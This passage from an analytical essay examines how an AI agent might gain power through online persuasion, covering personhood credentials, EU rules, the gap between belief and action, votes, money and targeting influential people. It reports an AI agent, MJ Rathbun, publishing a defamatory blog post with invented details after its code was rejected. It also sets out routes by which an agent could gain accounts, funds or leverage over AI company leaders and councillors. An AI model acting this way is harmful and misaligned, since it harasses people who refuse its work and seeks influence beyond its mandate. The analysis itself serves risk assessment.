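Open-weight models also weaken the case for restricting other models. When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers what similar models are already available. If an equally capable one has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for any one company, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Platform moderation doesn't have this problem, because a social network can remove a fake account whichever model wrote its posts.

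### Proving that a user is a person

A stronger sign-up check, known as proof of personhood, would require users to prove that they are human and don't already have an account. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A trusted issuer would give each person only one, and the person could show a website that they held it without revealing their name. Two websites couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same person, even if they compared records.

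In the replacement model, every new account would then require a new person. If 5% of accounts were removed each day, maintaining 1,000 accounts would take 50 new people a day, who would be far harder to find than 50 phone numbers.

World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, already runs a scheme of this kind. It scans people's irises and gives each person a digital ID. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data. EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is voluntary, so on its own it doesn't stop anyone from opening an account without one.

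X has tried a much weaker signal, a public label showing the country where an account is based. According to these labels, some accounts supporting Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement were based abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that X withdrew some of the information within hours and that its head of product admitted the data were "not 100%" accurate. Many readers might still have treated the labels as proof.

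Stronger checks could compromise users' privacy. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this by keeping names away from websites, but whoever issues them would have a great deal of power over who could speak online. People who lack documents or distrust the issuer could lose access.

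Anonymity also protects lawful speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. A resident who opposes the warehouse but works for its developer might have equally good reasons not to sign. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities from 2007 until 2012, when its Constitutional Court struck the law down, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. A well-designed credential would interfere less than that law, because users could stay anonymous to websites.

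Proof of personhood also wouldn't stop people from lending their accounts to an AI, and someone attached to a chatbot might do so gladly. The AI would get only one account per helper, so the scheme would limit fake crowds far more than it would limit an AI persuading people through a single account.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms more responsibility than US law does. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. They aren't automatically liable for each fake account, so their duty is still much weaker than a bank's duty to check each customer.

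The law also protects users from moderation mistakes. Platforms in the EU generally have to explain why they removed a post or reduced its visibility, and users can appeal. This makes shadow bans hard to justify, except against deceptive commercial spam.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. It found that the paid check mark deceived users because anyone could buy one without X properly checking their identity. It also objected to X's advertising records and to barriers that kept researchers from public data. Better access for researchers could help answer the questions that X's 2026 announcements left open.

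The EU's AI Act includes transparency rules on labelling, with a starting date of August 2026. Companies that make AI systems that talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that generate synthetic text, images or sound must mark it so that software can detect it, though the Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

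An open campaign against the warehouse could easily comply with these rules, and would lose little persuasive power over people who were already reading. A covert operator would probably ignore the rules, and editing often removes any hidden mark from text. If an agent started posting without its operator's knowledge, the legal duty to label the posts would probably still fall on the operator.

Strict enforcement could also harm honest users. Someone who uses AI to polish a letter to the council is expressing their own opinion, and AI-detection software can wrongly flag people who wrote every word themselves. The exception for human review protects many of these users, but it also allows a campaign in which one person quickly approves hundreds of articles.

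The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, including some open-weight ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, but its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ calculations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. A threshold based on computing power can therefore miss a model that is small and cheap to run but persuasive.

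## What an audience can be turned into

An AI agent whose accounts survive moderation may gain some readers who agree with it. They could vote the way it wants, talk about its cause, pressure someone, volunteer, send money or use their position at work, though most of these take more effort than agreeing.

### From believing to doing

People often don't do what they have decided to do. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, many of them about health. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so only about half of the change carried over into action.

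*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change, but changing it has less effect on what people do. A resident who shares an anti-warehouse post because all the neighbours have shared it may not spend an evening at a council meeting.

A message can also get people to act without changing their minds. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed about 60 million Facebook users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Voting records suggested that the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The same reminder without the pictures had no detectable effect. An agent can post reminders for free, but it has no long-standing friends whose pictures would get people's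 attention.

### Votes

Winning enough votes this way is hard because most elections take thousands. The best evidence comes from research on the Internet Research Agency's fake Twitter accounts in 2016. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their timelines. They then compared each person's preferred candidate in April with their vote in November.

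An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian campaign. But strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, so most of the effort went on people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month before the election, the average user's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians.

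Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 towards him. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a 0.78-point shift towards Trump among them would come to roughly 0.16 points across all voters, about a fifth of his margin in Wisconsin.

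The study didn't randomly assign who saw the posts, so it can't establish cause and effect. It covers only Twitter, and it would miss any damage from the public argument about Russian interference. The accounts were also run by people with state backing, in a race where most voters had already picked a side.

A local election might be easier. If a candidate were going to win a council seat by 30 votes, 16 of their voters switching to the runner-up would change the result. The agent would still have to find those 16 people in one ward.

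### Attention and pressure

Attention is easier to get, since one journalist or popular account can bring a lot of it. In February 2026, an AI agent got plenty of attention but not what it had asked for.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting tool for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), the task had the label "Good first issue", which marks work suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the code because the project requires a human who understands each contribution.

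The agent responded with an 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and it linked to the post in the public discussion of the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as fact.

The maintainers didn't give in. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a person either. By Dahl's subtraction, the agent's power over that decision was about zero.

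The attack did have other effects. Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply. By an informal count, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Nobody knows what the commenters would have thought otherwise. The technology site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the story because it included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

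Shambaugh believes the quick reply contained the damage, at least for now, and that most people would have been less prepared. That seems right. A volunteer who accepted bad code to avoid a public fight, or quit, would have given the agent leverage.

This is also the case in which an agent is most likely to have acted without direction. Its operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have given it a general instruction to fix scientific software and blog about the work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. This suggests that software was doing the work, but it doesn't establish whose idea the attack was.

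Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Gizmodo's *Its probably a bit much to say this AI agent cyberbullied* is more sceptical and finds some coverage too credulous.

### Volunteers

At the AI Village event, AI agents persuaded strangers to give up a few hours of their time. QAnon, a conspiracy movement that began before capable chatbots existed, suggests that anonymous text can persuade people to do much more.

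In October 2017 someone using the name Q began posting on 4chan, a free message board that doesn't require an account. Q claimed to be a government insider and wrote that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Nearly 5,000 posts followed over the next three years. Many were cryptic questions, so readers had to work out the answers together.

Two 4chan moderators and a YouTube creator helped Q find an audience by taking the posts to larger platforms. Other promoters followed, and some made money from it. Believers later held rallies and ran for office. In 2018 an armed believer blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured vehicle, and QAnon supporters were among the crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

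Even here, very few believers did anything so drastic. In a 2021 poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, about 15% of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles controlled the government, the media and finance. That is nearly 39 million adults, although many of them may never have read a post by Q. If 4,000 of them had committed serious acts, which is probably a large overestimate, that would be about one in 10,000.

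An AI agent could write posts like Q's at no cost. But other supposed insiders had posted on 4chan before Q, under names such as FBIAnon, and hardly anyone remembers them. Q had the luck or skill to attach the story to a sitting president with millions of devoted supporters. Q also had limited control over what followed. Believers developed their own theories, and the movement carried on after the posts stopped in December 2020. An agent that wanted a specific result, such as a vote against a warehouse, might find such a movement very hard to steer.

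### Money

An agent with no money can also get some from its audience. Truth Terminal is an AI account on X that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built from an open-weight Llama model. The Information reported that it had only a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen followed it in the summer of 2024 and started chatting with it. On 9 July he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

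That October an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on the account's posts, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within about a week the coins in circulation were worth nearly $300 million on paper, and the account's own wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* The wallet's value later passed $1 million. Selling that much of a joke currency would have lowered its price, so the account might not have been able to spend the full amount.

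It is unclear how much of this an AI did by itself. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the bot autonomous, while Protos reports that it often relied on human discretion. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing among the model's possible continuations, so some of the wit that attracted followers was Ayrey's. Ayrey also said the model had been funny enough to persuade its creator to act on its behalf.

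The people who paid had reasons besides loyalty. Andreessen was apparently funding an interesting project, and traders bought GOAT hoping to sell it for more. Also, the case is famous because it worked, and nobody has counted the bots that posted a wallet address and received nothing.

Payment checks had little effect on any of this, because anyone can send cryptocurrency to a wallet without knowing who owns it. They matter more when the owner wants to spend the money, because exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually ask for proof of identity, and most sellers want a card or a bank transfer. Ayrey could pass those checks. An agent without someone like him would be limited to sellers who take cryptocurrency directly, but these include the sellers of fake accounts and engagement. At the average US price, $50,000 would buy about 190,000 phone verifications, so even one gift of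 that size could remove the main limit on how many accounts an agent can open.

### A follower's bank account or job

A follower with a bank card can buy things for an agent. Suppose Ann, the resident who is attached to her chatbot, pays for advertisements against the warehouse. She passes her bank's checks because she owns the card and wants to buy the ads. The checks work as intended, but they cover only Ann, so the bank never learns that an AI asked her to pay.

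Romance fraudsters depend on the same gap, and banks have responded with warnings and delays. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse customers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters trick them into making bank transfers. This gives banks a strong reason to question odd payments. But if Ann knows the recipient is an AI and wants to help it, nobody has tricked her, and the bank may have no grounds to refuse the payment.

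Ann still can't spend more than she has, and a large or unusual payment may be delayed. If she lets the agent use her account to receive money from strangers and pass it on, her bank may suspect money laundering and close the account. She could also be prosecuted if the money turns out to be stolen. Either outcome would hurt Ann much more than the agent, which would lose a helper.

A follower's job can provide access that would be hard to buy, so one follower in the right position can do what thousands of others can't. Tina Peters, the elected clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, believed false claims that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen. In 2021 she used her position to let an unauthorised person copy data from the county's voting machines, and a jury convicted her in 2024. People spread the election claims without needing AI.

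Payment checks don't apply to this kind of access. Employers rely on passwords, activity logs and rules that require a second person's approval. Like the checks at Ann's bank, these controls test whether the employee has permission but do little to establish who suggested the idea.

### An estimate for an agent without money

A rough calculation shows which step holds an agent back the most:

people who act = people reached × persuasion effect × action rate

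The action rate is the share of newly persuaded people who then do something, such as attending a meeting. In the table, "sourced" means that the number comes from a study or report, though not necessarily one that measured it for an agent without money.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 200 (assumed) | 79,400 (sourced) | 32 million (sourced) |
| Persuasion effect | 0.7 points (sourced) | 1.8 points (sourced) | 13 points (sourced) |
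| Action rate | 0.125% (sourced) | 1% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) |
| People who act | 0.002 | 14 | 208,000 |

The low value for reach is the number of people who see a post that starts with 20 viewers and spreads unusually well. The middle value is the number of people who followed the Iranian network aimed at Americans, counting every follower as having seen its posts. The high value is the number of Americans who could have seen the Russian posts in 2016.

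The low value for the persuasion effect is the change in voting that Eady and colleagues cite for Facebook advertisements. The high value is Chen and colleagues' survey result, and the middle value is that result reduced to 14%, in line with their experts' median answer. The low action rate is the ratio of people at the GPT-4o vigil to signatures on the main petition. The other two action rates are guesses.

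The total in the bottom row ranges from nobody to a large political movement, so it is useless as a forecast. Changing one value at a time while keeping the other two at their middle level is more informative.

| Value changed | People who act at the low value | People who act at the high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 0.04 | 5,760 | 160,000 |
| Persuasion effect | 5.6 | 103 | 19 |
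| Action rate | 1.8 | 71 | 40 |

Reach matters most by far. Even with its maximum set at 79,400, it varies by a factor of about 400, ten times as much as the action rate. That maximum excludes the Russian state campaign, which an agent without money might never match.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes people act because the agent changed their minds. The one experiment that compared AI's effects on attitudes and on actions found no correlation between them. An agent could skip persuasion and look for people who already agree. If half of the 79,400 do, and a reminder gets one in 1,000 of them to act, about 40 people will act, nearly three times the middle estimate. The half and the one in 1,000 are both assumptions, but they suggest that an agent opposing the warehouse would do better to start with residents who already complain about lorries.

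### Why some expect persuasion to bring great power

Two essays written before the large experiments argue that AI persuasion could matter enormously. Both are mainly about governments, companies and movements that use AI as a tool, so they apply only indirectly to an AI agent acting for itself.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) expects gradual progress but argues that small gains can still change the world. His examples are a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better and one that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. An AI system could learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person, and no human propagandist has had that much data or such quick feedback.

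A 10% gain in the number of people each viewer brings in can greatly enlarge the audience of a movement that is already spreading, but it does little for a new account. If each viewer brings in 0.9 others on average, raising that to 0.99 multiplies the final audience by ten. If each brings in 0.2, which is closer to normal, raising it to 0.22 adds less than 3%.

Barnes concedes that short messages persuade very little and that people probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers. But friends and partners seem to influence people far more. This kind of influence is limited by the time it takes, and an AI companion has unlimited time. Over some months it might affect a person's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse would, but somebody else would choose which opinions it promoted. An AI assistant could gain similar influence by being right about everyday matters until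 its user trusted it on everything else.

This would also get around the problem that persuasion fades, because the AI wouldn't have to convince people permanently if they came back before the effect wore off.

Neither writer was confident. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a companion would become possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave the assistant the same chance, but called the numbers "very made-up", and thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that from the more usual scenarios, in which AI systems pursue bad goals. Kokotajlo put the chance that persuasion tools would turn out to be a more important problem than AI alignment at 5%.

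### Why others doubt it

The misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think fears of mass persuasion by AI are exaggerated. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read it. They mostly pay attention to sources they already know, and they judge new claims by what they already believe. Other campaigns can use AI too. Votes also depend on party loyalty, personal circumstances and many other things that a message can't easily change.

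The 2016 data fit this argument well, since news outlets and politicians far outnumbered the Russian accounts in people's timelines. DiResta leaves the question open.

Barnes has a good answer on short messages, but the studies that found small effects mostly tested small doses, such as a few minutes of television a week. They provide little evidence about the effects of a companion that someone talks to for an hour every night. The AI systems people now use daily also don't have to compete for attention in a feed, because their users come to them.

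That answer works better for a company with a popular chatbot than for an agent with a free account. Without an audience like the one OpenAI built for GPT-4o, an agent would first have to persuade people to talk to it every night.

Kokotajlo accepts that the balance of power might not change if competing groups all had equally good persuasion tools, but expects some groups to have much better tools than others. Larger movements would have more money and data, and would improve their tools faster. If so, an AI agent without money or data would probably lose to them.

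### A few well-placed people

The best reply to the doubters is that an AI may not need a large audience. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the leaders of AI companies would be the obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built, so an AI only slightly better than humans at persuasion might be able to win them over. The essay offers this as a guess about their psychology, and no experiment has tested it.

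Truth Terminal gives the idea some support, since one investor did more for it than all its other early followers. An agent can also keep trying. If it writes to 1,000 rich or powerful people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

But powerful people get requests from strangers every day, and many employ staff to keep those strangers away. $50,000 was also a small sum for Andreessen to give to an amusing project. Persuading a company's leader to hand over control of something important would be far harder, and colleagues, directors and regulators might object.

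In the warehouse case, the agent's chance of success depends heavily on the institution making the decision, including how closely its members are split. Suppose nine councillors are split 5–4 in favour, and the agent has a 10% chance of changing each supporter's mind in private, independently of the others. It needs to change the mind of at least one of the five supporters, and has a 41% chance of doing so. If the split is 7–2, it needs to change at least three of the seven, and its chance falls below 3%.
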